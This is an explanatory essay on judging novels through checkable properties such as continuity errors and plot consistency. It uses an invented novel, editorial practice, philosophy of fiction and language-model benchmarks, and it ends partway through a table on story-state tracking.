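# Judging a novel by checkable properties such as continuity and plot consistency

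## What does it mean to judge a novel by properties that can be checked?

Judging a novel by checkable properties means asking narrow questions about it, such as whether its dates agree or whether a character acts on something she has not yet learned. A checker can settle each question by pointing to specific passages or facts. Most people instead judge a novel holistically, giving a single verdict on the whole work without scoring its parts first, as a reader does when giving a book four stars or an editor does when accepting a manuscript. Replacing one hard judgment with several easier ones is called decomposition. For fiction, the easier judgments that researchers have studied most are about continuity errors, which are statements in a story that conflict with what the rest of the story establishes. A continuity error is one kind of plot hole, which is any inconsistency that breaks the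 logic of a storyline.

In *The Ferry House*, a novel invented for this example, Nora Pell turns nineteen in chapter 1, in March 1921. In chapter 4 she opens a letter from her brother Thomas in Lisbon, dated 14 June 1921, and learns that their father drowned himself. She burns the letter and tells nobody. Her father's study has stayed locked since his death, and the housekeeper, Mrs Crane, wears the only key around her neck. Nora's cousin Edwin, who hopes to marry her, cannot know what the letter said until she tells him in chapter 30, the last chapter.

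Suppose the draft contains four slips. In chapter 12, set that same autumn, Nora says she is twenty-two. Thomas asks in his letter about flood damage to the boathouse, but the flood happens in August, in chapter 9. In chapter 15, Edwin carries a book out of the study while Mrs Crane is in London with her key. In chapter 20, he consoles Nora about her father's suicide.

Checking Nora's age takes two passages and a subtraction, and checking the letter takes two passages and a calendar. An author who sees either pair side by side has little to dispute. The study case is less clear-cut, because the author can always reply that Edwin climbed in at the window, and the checker must then decide whether the text allows for that. The secret is harder still. Chapter 4 shows Nora burning the letter, and chapter 20 shows Edwin knowing what it said. Those two passages raise the suspicion of an error, but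 confirming it requires reading the fifteen chapters between them to make sure nobody tells him.

*Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) turned this idea of pointing into a formal task. It gave language models short stories, most of them under 1,200 words, and asked them to identify the sentences that contain the error and the sentences that the error contradicts. A model got no credit on this task for saying only that a story contained an error.

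Other questions about *The Ferry House* cannot be settled by checking the text, such as whether the middle drags, whether Nora's silence is believable in a girl of nineteen, and whether the confession in chapter 30 is moving. Good critics quote passages to support their answers to these questions too, but a second reader can accept every quotation and still disagree.

### Three layers of a judgment

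Many properties of a novel fall between Nora's age and the force of her confession, in that people can put them into words but no simple program can compute them. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, divide human preference along these lines. They collected real verdicts on texts in seven fields, including short fiction, and tried to predict them in three ways.

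The bottom layer consists of programs, which always return the same answer for the same text. The programs that best predicted upvotes on short stories included one that roughly measures the plot's arc from paragraphing and the density of action, and one that checks how specific the world-building is.

The middle layer holds criteria that someone can write down and a judge can score. In such studies, the judge is usually a language-model judge, which is a language model that a researcher prompts to score a text or report its faults. The researcher might use a prompt such as "Rate from 1 to 5 how believable Nora's silence is." A rubric is a written list of such criteria whose separate scores are combined. A rubric for *The Ferry House* might give ten points each to dialogue, pacing and the ending. The most predictive criteria that Spangher and colleagues found for stories included deliberate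 contrasts of image and tone, and prose that can be read aloud without a stumble.

The top layer is whatever readers agree on but cannot state. For example, most readers might prefer a draft in which Nora confesses at the window to one in which she confesses at the table, without being able to say why. To capture such preferences, the researchers trained another model directly on the texts and the verdicts, and measured how much better it predicted than the programs and criteria did. They call the difference an articulability gap. It excludes purely personal taste, since the layer covers only what readers share. The researchers do not claim to have shown that this difference in prediction consists of tacit knowledge in the philosophers' sense. A better judge can also shrink the gap by detecting qualities that a weaker one misses.

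The measure for all three layers is AUC, the chance that a model ranks a preferred text above a non-preferred one. A model that puts the preferred story first in seven pairs out of ten has an AUC of 0.7. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For example, on a mathematics question-and-answer site, programs that checked correctness reached an AUC of at most 0.55 in predicting which answers were accepted, while written criteria such as "no hidden assumptions" reached about 0.65. Correctness is about as checkable as a property can be, but it hardly predicted acceptance, perhaps because most answers people post there are correct anyway.

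A program can do only part of the work of checking continuity. It can subtract 19 from 22 once somebody has extracted both ages from the prose, but a reader, human or machine, has to decide whether Edwin could have learned the secret. "Checkable" therefore covers more than "verifiable by a program". None of the three leading programs for short stories compares one passage with another, so a low score for programs is weak evidence of how useful continuity checks are.

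### Splitting by property and by passage

The work of checking a novel can be divided by property or by passage. When it is divided by property, each checker reads the entire book for one thing, such as the timeline, the characters, or what each person knows. When it is divided by passage, each checker reads one chapter and checks everything in it.

OpenAI took the second route when it trained a model to summarize whole books. The model first summarized small sections and then summarized those summaries, because people take a long time to evaluate outputs about an entire book (*Summarizing books with human feedback*, 2021).

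An evaluation can also divide a novel by both chapter and aspect. *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (Yang and Jin, 2025) studied 600 recent novels averaging 121,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read. It drew eight aspects from readers' reviews, including plot, characters and emotional impact. In one of its methods, a language model scores each chapter on such aspects, using a summary of the earlier chapters as context, and the book's score is the average of the chapter scores. Another method condenses the novel into a plot summary, a character analysis and some sample paragraphs, and then judges those.

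Judging a novel chapter by chapter can miss contradictions between chapters. Nora's age is wrong only in light of both chapter 1 and chapter 12, so a checker that sees one chapter at a time can find the error only if the summary of earlier chapters mentions her birthday. Averaging the chapter scores can also hide a serious failure. If twenty-nine chapters of *The Ferry House* score 4 out of 5 and the last scores 1, the mean is 3.9, but a reader who felt betrayed by the ending may well give the book two stars. Splitting the judgment by property instead lets a checker compare distant chapters, but it requires a full reading of the novel for each property. It also leaves open how to weigh a broken timeline against a heroine who feels alive.

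### How publishers divide the work

Book publishing has long assigned checking a manuscript's consistency and judging its quality to different editors. *Professional Editorial Standards 2024* (2024), the code of the national association Editors Canada, sets out four stages of editing: structural editing, stylistic editing, copy editing and proofreading. Consistency is chiefly the copy editor's responsibility. The copy editor keeps a style sheet, a running record of the choices made in the text, and resolves variations in "terminology, logic and mechanics". The acquisitions editor weighs a manuscript's quality, originality and commercial prospects and decides whether to pitch it to the publisher.

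The two kinds of work overlap. Under the same standards, structural editors are expected to catch anachronisms in fiction, which is a factual check, and stylistic editors are expected to "ensure there are no boring passages", which takes judgment. Editors who evaluate manuscripts work somewhere between the two. They write the author a long memo that resembles a rubric without scores, usually with set headings such as characterization, dialogue, plot and believability so that they don't overlook anything.

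In fiction, a style sheet also records facts about the invented world. *Creating style sheets for fiction* (Hammett, 2023) recommends an entry for each character with age, birth date, appearance and family; a timeline; a note of what happens in every chapter; and a list of plot threads to check whether the ending resolves them. In *The Importance of Style Sheets* (2010), the copyeditor Hoak adds the page where she first met each item, so that when she queries a change she can show the author a specific page to check it against.

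Time causes the most trouble. The fiction timeline taught in an Editorial Freelancers Association course tracks relative references ("three weeks later"), fixed dates, parallel storylines and the seasons. For *Maintaining Continuity*, Schmidt (2015) interviewed a Random House copy editor who had come across characters who ate breakfast and then drove from Philadelphia to Boston before lunch, and New Yorkers who wore overcoats for eleven months of the year. The copy editor found such slips almost as often in stories with simple timelines as in those with complicated ones. Search-and-replace tools catch a misspelled name far more easily than a wrong day of the week, so a person has to keep checking the timeline.

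She also mentioned two blue-eyed parents with a brown-eyed baby, which could reflect an author's shaky grasp of genetics or hint at an affair. A check can reveal the inconsistency, but somebody still has to decide whether the author meant it. That is why a copy editor tends to send a query, whereas a proofreader would simply correct a comma.

Writers of series have to keep details consistent across books, so they keep a "series bible", a reference file on the fictional world. The Australian Writers' Centre's *How to create a book series bible* suggests noting the season of each key event so that two books don't place two summers too close together. In film, a script supervisor tracks continuity. ScreenSkills' *Script supervisor (Film and TV Drama)* explains that crews usually shoot scenes out of story order, so the supervisor first breaks the script down by scene and story day, listing cast,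 actions, wardrobe and props, and then keeps written and photographic records of every take. The supervisor is responsible for whether the pieces fit together, but not for whether people will want to watch the result.

Editors use the term error correction rate for the percentage of a document's errors that the editor caught. Computer scientists call the same quantity recall, and pair it with precision, the share of reported errors that are real. Recall alone is not enough, because a checker that flags every sentence has perfect recall but is useless. Suppose a checker reports five problems in *The Ferry House*, of which three are among the four slips and two are false alarms. Its recall is three out of four, or 75 percent, and its precision is three out of five, or 60 percent.

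Editors Canada notes that people have proposed acceptable rates but that research does not yet support them. This is partly because measuring recall requires knowing how many errors a text contains, and nobody knows that for a real manuscript. Researchers get around this by planting errors themselves.

### Why people who train and supervise AI care

A publisher needs one verdict per book, but training a language model by reinforcement learning takes a great many, because the model makes many attempts and a score for each one steers it toward better ones. This is fairly straightforward when a program can supply the scores, as when tests show whether code runs. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studies two "fuzzy" tasks, for which no such program exists: writing 1,000-word short stories and planning experiments in AI alignment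 research. A stronger language model stood in for the human expert. Training directly on its scores brought large gains but took up to roughly 100,000 graded samples. If each sample were a novel that took eight hours to read, one person would need 800,000 hours, or about 400 working years, to read them all. The scores were also inconsistent. When the expert model graded the same story again, its marks varied with a standard deviation of four to five points out of 100.

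The AI researcher Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five things that help: agreement on what counts as a good solution, checks that take seconds, the ability to run many checks at once, a close link between the check and real quality, and a way to rank solutions by degree. A verdict on a whole novel does badly on most of these. The check on Nora's age does well on the first three but poorly on the fourth, because a book can get every age right and still be dull. The "law" is a rule of thumb. Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most popular benchmarks, but he grants that benchmarks that are hard to verify are unlikely to become popular, so the sample is biased toward verifiable tasks.

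Some checks are slow. Wei points out that checking all the facts in an essay can take longer than writing it. In a novel, confirming one reported contradiction takes a minute, but finding every contradiction takes the kind of close reading that copy editors are paid to do. The economic case for checks therefore depends on having a machine find the contradictions and a person confirm them.

That division of labor is a simple case of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI work that they cannot fully evaluate unaided. An editor who cannot read a thousand machine-written novels might instead rule on ten flagged pairs of passages from each. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes a 2016 definition about making good use of limited human oversight and a 2022 definition about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of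 the relevant skills. Novels fit the 2016 definition better, because people are able to judge novels, just not very many of them. Ye and Benton likewise study work that experts could evaluate if there were less of it.

Decomposition, one of the standard proposals for scalable oversight, breaks a hard task into subtasks that people can supervise more easily. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) doubt that existing methods can combine the subtask answers when their errors are correlated. For example, three checkers who all work from the same faulty timeline of *The Ferry House* will agree, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

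## When is a contradiction in a story an error?

Anyone who wants to count the errors in a novel first has to decide what counts as one. Ahuja and colleagues, whose benchmark required models to point to both sides of a contradiction, also gave a formal definition. They treat a story *f* as a set *F* of propositions that are all true in the world of the story. A proposition φ in that set is a continuity error if the remaining propositions imply its negation:

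isTrue(*f*, *F* ∖ {φ}) ⇒ isTrue(*f*, ¬φ)

Here *F* ∖ {φ} is the set without φ, and ¬φ means that φ is false. In *The Ferry House*, the set includes "Nora turned nineteen in March 1921" from chapter 1, and "it is now autumn 1921" and "Nora is twenty-two" from chapter 12. The first two statements imply that Nora is nineteen, not twenty-two, so "Nora is twenty-two" is a continuity error.

Chapter 1 also fails the same test. If the checker removes the birthday instead, the two statements from chapter 12 imply that Nora cannot have turned nineteen that March. The test therefore shows that the three statements cannot all be true, but not which one the author should change. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) settles this by convention. Its benchmark of contradictions in long machine-written stories, ConStory-Bench, treats the earlier passage as the fact and the later one as the contradiction.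 For Thomas's letter, this convention marks the August flood in chapter 9 as the error, although the more likely mistake is his remark about flood damage in chapter 4.

Taken literally, the definition also counts far too many statements as errors, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose a checker removes the unrelated statement that the housekeeper's name is Mrs Crane. The remaining statements still include the three incompatible ones about Nora, so they imply everything, including that the housekeeper has some other name. One slip about Nora's age would therefore make every sentence of the novel a continuity error. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that anything is trivially true in an impossible story. They call that treatment too harsh for accidental slips, but leave the solution to philosophers of fiction.

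### What readers bring to a story

Many contradictions also depend on an unstated assumption. In *Citizen Kane*, Kane dies alone, and reporters then try to discover the meaning of his dying words. Viewers must themselves supply the premise that a man who dies alone has no one to hear him, because nobody in the film states it.

To cover such cases, Ahuja and colleagues add some of the reader's beliefs to the premises. Let *B* be the things the reader believes, and let *W* be the world as the reader believes it to be. The beliefs that carry over into the story are

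TF(*F*) = { *p* in *B* : the nearest world to *W* with *F* and *p* is closer than the nearest with *F* and ¬*p* }

A statement in a story is a continuity error if the rest of the story, together with the beliefs readers carry over from the real world, implies that it is false. For example, Conan Doyle never states that Sherlock Holmes lives closer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo, but readers can still take it as true because a London with its stations rearranged would be less like the one they know.

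This extension makes some verdicts depend on the reader. When Edwin carries a book out of the locked study, the propositions in the novel conflict only if the reader adds that people cannot walk through locked doors, which everybody believes, and that the study has no other way in, which is a guess. Two readers can therefore apply the definition correctly and disagree about whether the scene contains an error, because one pictures an open window and the other pictures bars across it.

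The benchmark's planted errors vary in the same way. One story begins on a late October afternoon and later mentions branches in bloom. Anyone who knows when trees usually blossom will see a contradiction. In another, Sir Launcelot is gentle, courteous and quick to rejoice in other knights' renown, but an altered sentence gives him an aloof demeanor and a "singular pursuit of personal glory". The pursuit of glory is hard to reconcile with the earlier description, but he could be both courteous and aloof.

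Ahuja and colleagues settled these questions by majority vote. At least three annotators judged each planted error, and about 30 percent of the altered stories did not make it into the benchmark. The researchers also showed annotators some errors that models had reported in the original stories, which were assumed to have none. The annotators upheld 8 of 37 reports from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 2 of 54 from OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini. Some reports that would have counted as false alarms were therefore errors that most annotators accepted once they were pointed out.

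### What is true in an inconsistent story?

The idea of comparing worlds comes from the philosopher David Lewis. In *Truth in fiction*, Lewis (1978) counts a claim as true in a story if it is true in the closest of the worlds where somebody tells the story as known fact. "Closest" means most like our own world in one version of the analysis, and most like the world as the community that produced the story believed it to be in another.

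The two versions can give opposite answers. Badura and Berto (2018), in *Truth in Fiction, Impossible Worlds, and Belief Revision*, imagine a medieval tale whose author never mentions astronomy. The Earth revolves around the Sun in that tale under the first version, but the Sun revolves around the Earth under the second. They object to the second version because an author may reject what the surrounding society believes. It would make Nazi racial doctrine true of the Jewish hero of a novel written in Nazi Germany by an opponent of the regime. The same choice arises whenever a checker relies on background knowledge. Ahuja and colleagues use the beliefs of the reader, who may live centuries after the author.

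Inconsistent stories are a problem for either version. In the Sherlock Holmes stories, Dr Watson has a single war wound, which is sometimes in his shoulder and sometimes in his leg. (Accounts of the locations differ. Badura and Berto put the second at the knee, and Ahuja and colleagues have the wound move from his left arm to his knee.) Nobody could tell these stories as known fact in any possible world, so there are no worlds to examine, and every statement about Holmes and Watson comes out trivially true.

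Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, proposes deleting parts of an inconsistent story to leave consistent fragments, then working out what is true in each. For Isaac Asimov's *The End of Eternity*, which he thinks changes its conception of time travel partway through, a fragment might be the whole book without its final chapters. Lewis had earlier counted a statement as true in the story only if it was true in every fragment. He came to prefer counting it as true if it was true in at least one, because the stricter method discards things the author explicitly wrote. Under the looser method, it is true that Watson's wound is in his shoulder, and true that it is in his leg, but not true that he has wounds in both.

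This allows Nora to be nineteen in one fragment of *The Ferry House* and twenty-two in another, without changing the rest of the novel. We can also use fragments to repair the formal definition, by counting φ as an error only if some *consistent* part of the remaining story implies its negation. The statement of Mrs Crane's name is then not an error, because no consistent part of the novel implies that she has a different one. Only the statements about Nora's birthday, her age and the date of chapter 12 could be errors.

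The fragment methods work for slips, but Badura and Berto point out that some authors contradict themselves deliberately. In Graham Priest's short story "Sylvan's Box", the narrator opens a box that is completely empty and also has a figurine in it. Under Lewis's looser method, it is true that the box is empty and true that it contains something, but not that it is both at once, which is the point of the story. Other philosophers have suggested that the narrator is mistaken, but Badura and Berto reply that he checks by touch and that a colleague confirms what he saw.

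Their own account adds impossible worlds, where a contradiction can be true without making everything else true. They rank possible and impossible worlds by how plausible a reader would find them, and treat reading as revising one's beliefs in response to what the narrator says. The box can then be both empty and full without the narrator also levitating in a tutu. If they are right, a checker can prove that a story contains a contradiction even when the author has nothing to fix.

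### Plot holes and cheap plot tricks

According to Ahuja and colleagues' summary of *Cheap Plot Tricks, Plot Holes, and Narrative Design* (2009), the narrative theorist Marie-Laure Ryan counts an inconsistency in a story's logic or its characters' motives as a plot hole only if it is inadvertent. A plot hole is harmless if the flawed element has a symbolic rather than causal role, and unbridgeable if it damages the plot. Ahuja and colleagues list Kane's unheard last words in *Citizen Kane* as harmless. Their unbridgeable example is "Little Red Riding Hood", in which the hungry wolf meets the girl alone in the forest but, instead of eating her there, runs ahead to eat her grandmother and wait in bed.

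Ryan separates the author's plotting from the characters'. The wolf's delay makes sense as the author's plan, since the bedroom scene depends on it, but makes little sense as the wolf's. In *The Ferry House*, the slip in Nora's age is harmless as long as nothing in the plot depends on it. Edwin's premature sympathy in chapter 20 is much more serious, because the confession in chapter 30 loses its purpose if he already knows. The formal definition treats both slips alike, and Ahuja and colleagues deliberately leave out the distinction between harmless and unbridgeable holes. A count of continuity errors therefore does not measure how much damage they do.

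Cheap plot tricks are a different kind of fault because they need not contradict anything. Ryan's examples include overused devices, wildly improbable coincidences, and the *deus ex machina*, a sudden intervention that resolves a hopeless situation. Suppose the author repairs chapter 15 of *The Ferry House* by letting Edwin find a spare key under a flowerpot and changing the line about Mrs Crane's key being the only one. This removes the contradiction but adds a convenient coincidence. A checker that looks only for contradictions would score the change as an improvement.

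### Sorting errors by how much interpretation they need

Li and colleagues divide contradictions into five categories: timeline and plot logic, characterization, world-building and setting, factual and detail consistency, and narrative and style. These contain nineteen subtypes, each with written instructions for a language-model judge. The categories are based on subject matter, so the easiest and hardest checks are often in the same category. Sorting the subtypes by how much interpretation they need produces quite different groups.

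| Interpretation needed | Subtypes | What the checker has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Little | Appearance mismatches; nomenclature confusions (wrong or changing names); quantitative mismatches; absolute time contradictions; duration contradictions; simultaneity contradictions; geographical contradictions | Whether two passages describe the same thing at the same time |
| Some | Memory contradictions; knowledge contradictions; skill fluctuations; core rules violations; social norms violations; perspective confusions | Whether anything in the story explains the change or exception |
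| Much | Causeless effects; causal logic violations; abandoned plot elements; forgotten abilities; tone inconsistencies; style shifts | Whether the story needed something it lacks, or whether a change suits it |

Eye color is one of the easiest things to check for contradictions, and tone is one of the hardest. In one machine-written story, Dorian's eyes are blue and later emerald, to match his twin's. For tone, the judge looks for "inappropriate tonal shifts without narrative justification", and the sample error in its instructions is a solemn funeral at which Bob slips on a banana peel. But a comic novelist might have written the funeral to set up that fall. The judge therefore has to decide whether a shift is appropriate, which is the kind of judgment that splitting the evaluation into separate checks was supposed to make unnecessary.

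Some subtypes are hard to check because the evidence is something missing from the text. In *Game of Thrones*, which Ahuja and colleagues cite for its unresolved storylines, Quaithe makes prophecies that the story never resolves. A checker can quote a prophecy but has no contradicting passage to quote with it, so it has to read everything that follows and then decide whether the prophecy was important enough to need a resolution. Li and colleagues allow for this by requiring the judge to supply a contradicting quotation only where one applies.

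Even when a checker quotes two passages as evidence of a contradiction, it can be wrong if it ignores their context. Li and colleagues print five reports from their automatic checker as representative detections, and at least two of them look wrong. In one, a narrator lives beneath the ruins of a forgotten opera house and later recalls a night when it was full of life. The checker reports a contradiction, but the opera house could have fallen into ruin after that night. In another, a first-person narrator describes a trembling cabin and another man's grief. The checker reports a switch from third person to first, but a first-person narrator can describe other people without any change in point of view.

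A third report is doubtful. The narrator has been hitchhiking since he was twenty-one, "a full decade before the millennium turned", and elsewhere tells someone that he has been doing it for about six years. The checker takes the first statement to mean that he has been hitchhiking for ten years. But it could just as well mean that he started around 1990, and the two statements would then agree if the conversation takes place around 1996. Durations need little interpretation, but only once the checker has worked out what each one measures.

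### Errors against the real world

An anachronism need not contradict anything else in the story. In the film *Titanic*, Jack mentions fishing at Lake Wissota, a man-made lake that dates from 1917, five years after the ship sank. A checker could read the whole script and find no line that contradicts him. Li and colleagues' sample errors include a lady in Victorian London who texts a friend from her iPhone, and a doctor who reads a patient's blood pressure from a stethoscope. Their taxonomy has no separate category for mistakes about the real world. Its factual and detail consistency category covers details within the story, and modern slang in a historical setting counts as a knowledge contradiction.

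If a checker applies the extended definition, the verdict on an anachronism again depends on the audience. Practically everyone knows that Victorians had no iPhones, but few viewers know the age of Lake Wissota, so for most of them its mention in *Titanic* is not a contradiction. It makes more sense to check for real-world errors separately, against a reference work. The lake's date is then as checkable as Nora's age, provided the checker knows to look it up. The checker still cannot tell from a reference work whether the author departed from history by accident, since writers of alternate history do so on purpose.

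### Lies, dreams and talking horses

In chapter 12, Nora only says that she is twenty-two. Applying the formal definition to her assumed that this was true, but a character can lie. If she is trying to persuade a solicitor that she is old enough to collect an inheritance due at twenty-one, her answer is a lie with an obvious motive. If she is chatting to a cousin who was at her birthday party, it is probably the author's slip. A checker has to guess why she said it, because it will report the lie as an error if it records every line of dialogue as fact, and it will miss the slip if it records only "Nora says she is twenty-two".

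Lewis discussed a song in which the singer plays a stockman named Ugly Dave, who boasts more and more extravagantly about his riding and shearing. Within the fiction, Dave is lying, although he never admits it. Lewis could not explain how pretending to be a man who is lying differs from pretending to be one who is telling the truth, but he thought the distinction was intuitively clear.

Narrators raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Badura and Berto adopt the rule that whatever a reliable narrator explicitly states is true in the story. But conflicting statements are one way readers discover that a narrator is unreliable, so a checker cannot always establish that a narrator is reliable before looking for contradictions.

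Dreams cause less trouble if the author marks them clearly, since events in a dream do not have to agree with events outside it. But suppose the author reveals in chapter 30 that Nora dreamed all of chapter 20. Edwin's knowledge then needs no explanation, because the Edwin who consoled her was part of the dream. A checker that reports errors as it reads would already have reported his knowledge as an error. Li and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish surprise endings and deliberately delayed information from real errors, because it labels content as either consistent or contradictory.

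The extended definition also handles genre poorly. Suppose a horse speaks once in a fairy tale, and nothing else in the tale depends on it. If a checker removes that sentence, the rest of the tale and the reader's beliefs imply that the horse did not speak, because horses cannot talk in the worlds closest to the reader's own. The definition therefore counts the horse's speech as a continuity error. Readers avoid this conclusion because they also have beliefs about fairy tales, which language models sometimes fail to apply. But when models retold fairy tales in modern settings, Ahuja and colleagues counted a talking horse as an inconsistency if no character reacted to it.

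Characters' reactions are also evidence of what an author intended. The narrator of "Sylvan's Box" sits down hard in an armchair and then checks the box again, which would be strange if Priest had contradicted himself by accident. But the absence of a reaction proves little. In Will Self's *Great Apes*, which Badura and Berto use as an example, a man wakes up as an ape in a society where apes rank above humans, and the other apes have no reason to be surprised by their own customs.

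### Which properties are checkable in the strict sense?

A property is strictly checkable if two people who disagree about it can settle the matter by consulting the same passages and facts they both accept. Ages, dates, durations, names, physical appearance, quantities and locations meet this standard when the passages being compared come from a reliable narrator and belong to the same layer of the story. Real-world facts also meet it, but checking them requires an outside source. The rules of an invented world come close if the author has stated them without exceptions.

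To check whether a character could know a secret, someone must read everything between the moment the secret arises and the moment the character acts on it. Even then, another reader can argue that the character learned it in a conversation the novel doesn't show. A checker can supply quotations that help a person judge motives, causes, abandoned plotlines, tone and style, but the quotations do not settle the question.

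By this standard, the date of Thomas's letter is the clearest of the four slips in *The Ferry House*, as long as his remark refers to the August flood. Nora's age is nearly as clear, once a reader has ruled out a lie. Even in these two cases, a checker can establish at most a contradiction from the passages alone. Whether it is a mistake depends on what the author was trying to do, and to judge that, the checker needs either the author's answer or a reader's judgment of the whole book.

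## How does a checker find a contradiction in a long story?

The simplest method compares every sentence of the novel with every other sentence and checks whether both can be true. At fifteen words a sentence, a novel of 100,000 words has about 6,700 sentences, which form about 22 million pairs (*n*(*n* − 1)/2 for *n* sentences). A computer can make that many comparisons, but they would produce too many false alarms for an editor to review. If the checker wrongly reports one harmless pair in a thousand, it produces about 22,000 false reports, which would take nine working weeks to review at a minute each. Even if the checker also caught all four slips in *The Ferry House*, only about one report in 5,500 would be real.

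Ahuja and colleagues tried this method on their short stories with an entailment model, which reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Their model classified about 91 percent of the pairs in a standard test correctly, so one false alarm in a thousand is probably optimistic. Swapping the two sentences can change the model's answer, and checking a novel in both orders would take 44 million comparisons. The model scored close to zero at locating the errors planted in the short stories.

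The main difficulty is that two sentences that seem contradictory on their own can be consistent in context. In one fairy tale that Ahuja and colleagues discuss, a dragon is in a year-long sleep, his brothers wake him, and he chases the prince. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku summarized the tale, it left out the waking and so created a real contradiction, with the dragon giving chase while asleep. Similarly, *The Ferry House* could say in chapter 2 that Nora has never seen the sea and in chapter 25 that she remembers the sea at Lisbon, as long as she visits Thomas in between.

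Comparing pairs also misses contradictions that appear only when three or more sentences are read together. The contradiction about Nora's age involves three statements, and the one about Edwin's visit to the locked study involves at least three. A novel of 6,700 sentences contains about 50 billion sets of three, so a checker cannot simply compare larger sets instead.

### Simulating what each character knows

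Edwin's knowledge of the suicide is an error because nobody in the story tells him about it. A checker can detect this kind of error by simulating the story and tracking what each character has had the chance to learn.

Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, represents what a character knows by the situations she considers possible. She knows a claim if it is true in all of them. Suppose that before chapter 4, Nora and Edwin both consider two situations possible: her father drowned by accident, or he drowned himself. Neither of them, then, knows how he died. *Dynamic* epistemic logic adds rules for how events change these possibilities. When Nora reads the letter, she rules out the accident, but Edwin is not in the room, so his possibilities don't change. In chapter 20 he consoles her about the suicide, which requires him to know about it. The program reports an error because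 the accident is still among his possibilities.

*Character Beliefs in Story Generation* (Eger and Martens, 2020) uses this logic to keep characters' beliefs consistent while a program writes a story. Davids (2022) applied epistemic logic to finding plot holes, but according to Ahuja and colleagues, the method only works on stories whose events have been put into structured form.

That requirement leaves most of the work to whoever prepares the events. The program needs entries such as "Nora reads the letter; nobody else is present" and "Edwin refers to the suicide; he must know of it". The novel might have only Edwin's line "He must have been so alone at the end." Somebody has to decide whether he means the suicide or just the death, which is the difficult part of the check. The list of events must also be complete. If it leaves out a conversation in chapter 17 in which Thomas tells Edwin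 everything, the program will report a contradiction that isn't there.

The standard logic also assumes that characters reason perfectly, so anyone who knows the clues knows everything that follows from them. In a detective novel, every character who noticed all the clues would then know who the murderer was as soon as the last one appeared.

### How ConStory-Checker works

Language models can look for contradictions directly in a story's prose. To score the machine-written stories in their benchmark, Li and colleagues built ConStory-Checker, a four-step process that uses OpenAI's o4-mini as the judge.

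1. **Extraction.** The model scans the story under five separate prompts, one for each category of error, and picks out passages that might be involved in a contradiction. For *The Ferry House*, the timeline prompt might pick out Nora's birthday, the date on Thomas's letter and the August flood.
2. **Pairing.** It compares the extracted passages with one another and labels each pair consistent or contradictory.
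3. **Evidence.** For each contradiction, it records the reasoning, the two quotations with their positions, and the type of error.
4. **Report.** It puts everything into a fixed format that other programs can read.

Extraction makes pairing practical. If it leaves 200 passages, there are 19,900 pairs, and the same false-alarm rate of one in a thousand gives about 20 false reports instead of 22,000. But a contradiction goes unnoticed if extraction skips either side of it. In practice, the model may extract and pair passages in a single reading, since the printed prompts call for a passage to be returned together with the one that contradicts it.

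A report on Thomas's letter would quote his question about the boathouse, dated 14 June, and the sentence in chapter 9 where the river floods in August. It would classify the problem as an absolute time contradiction and explain why the two statements can't both be true. Language models sometimes make up quotations, but if the report quotes exactly, an ordinary text search can show whether each quotation is real.

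The categories overlap, however. The timeline prompt and the prompt for factual details both cover ages that do not fit the time that has passed, so the checker could report Nora's age twice. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, point out that the benchmark's released code counts how many of the nineteen subtypes of error appear in a story, not how many contradictions. Four wrong dates would therefore count as one error, and Nora's age would count as two if the checker reported it under two subtypes.

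To test ConStory-Checker, Li and colleagues had another language model write 200 stories containing 1,000 deliberate errors. The checker found 55 percent of them, and 88 percent of its reports matched a planted error. It did best on characters and facts, where it found just over 60 percent, and worst on narrative and style, where it found 35 percent. The share of its reports that were correct could be somewhat higher than 88 percent, because the test would have counted a report of a real but unplanned error as false.

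Two professional web novelists read the same stories and found far fewer errors, 17 percent according to the paper's text and 14 percent according to its table. But they earned one dollar per story and finished all 200 within two days. Even if they worked ten hours a day, they had only six minutes per story, including the time to write up every error with both quotations. The comparison shows that the checker finds more errors than hurried readers do, but it is weak evidence about copy editors, who work through a manuscript slowly and keep notes.

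### Keeping a record of the story

Another group of methods builds on those notes. A copy editor with a style sheet can check Nora's age in chapter 12 without rereading chapter 1. Similarly, a program can check each new chapter against a story state, a structured record of what the story has established so far. Whether a checker needs this record depends on the kind of error. Li and colleagues found that in machine-written stories, the conflicting passages were on average 31 percent of the story's length apart for contradictions about geography, but only 5 percent for confusions of narrative perspective. A checker reading one chapter at a time could find many of the perspective errors, but it would need a record of earlier chapters to find the geography errors.

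Wan and Chen built NSTAgent, a program that has a language model write a novel chapter by chapter while maintaining such a record. The state after chapter *t* has three collections. *C* describes each character's current location, goals, relationships, knowledge, possessions and condition. *P* lists past events that may matter later. *F* lists future requirements, the promises that the story has made and not yet kept, such as a planted clue or an expected confrontation. After each chapter, the model submits its changes, and the program applies them as follows:

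*C*ₜ = *C*ₜ₋₁ ◁ Δ*C*

*P*ₜ = *P*ₜ₋₁ ∪ Δ*P*

*F*ₜ = (*F*ₜ₋₁ ∪ Δ*F*⁺) ∖ Δ*F*⁻

The Δ terms are the changes from the new chapter. The symbol ◁ means that a new description of a character replaces the old one. Past events only accumulate. The program adds new promises (Δ*F*⁺) to the list and removes the ones that the chapter has kept (Δ*F*⁻). Three chapters of *The Ferry House* might change the state like this:

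| Chapter | Characters | Past events | Future requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **New:** Nora is at home and does not know how her father died. Edwin hopes to marry her and does not know either. Mrs Crane wears the only key to the study. | **Added:** Nora turns nineteen in March 1921. | **Added:** reveal how the father died. |
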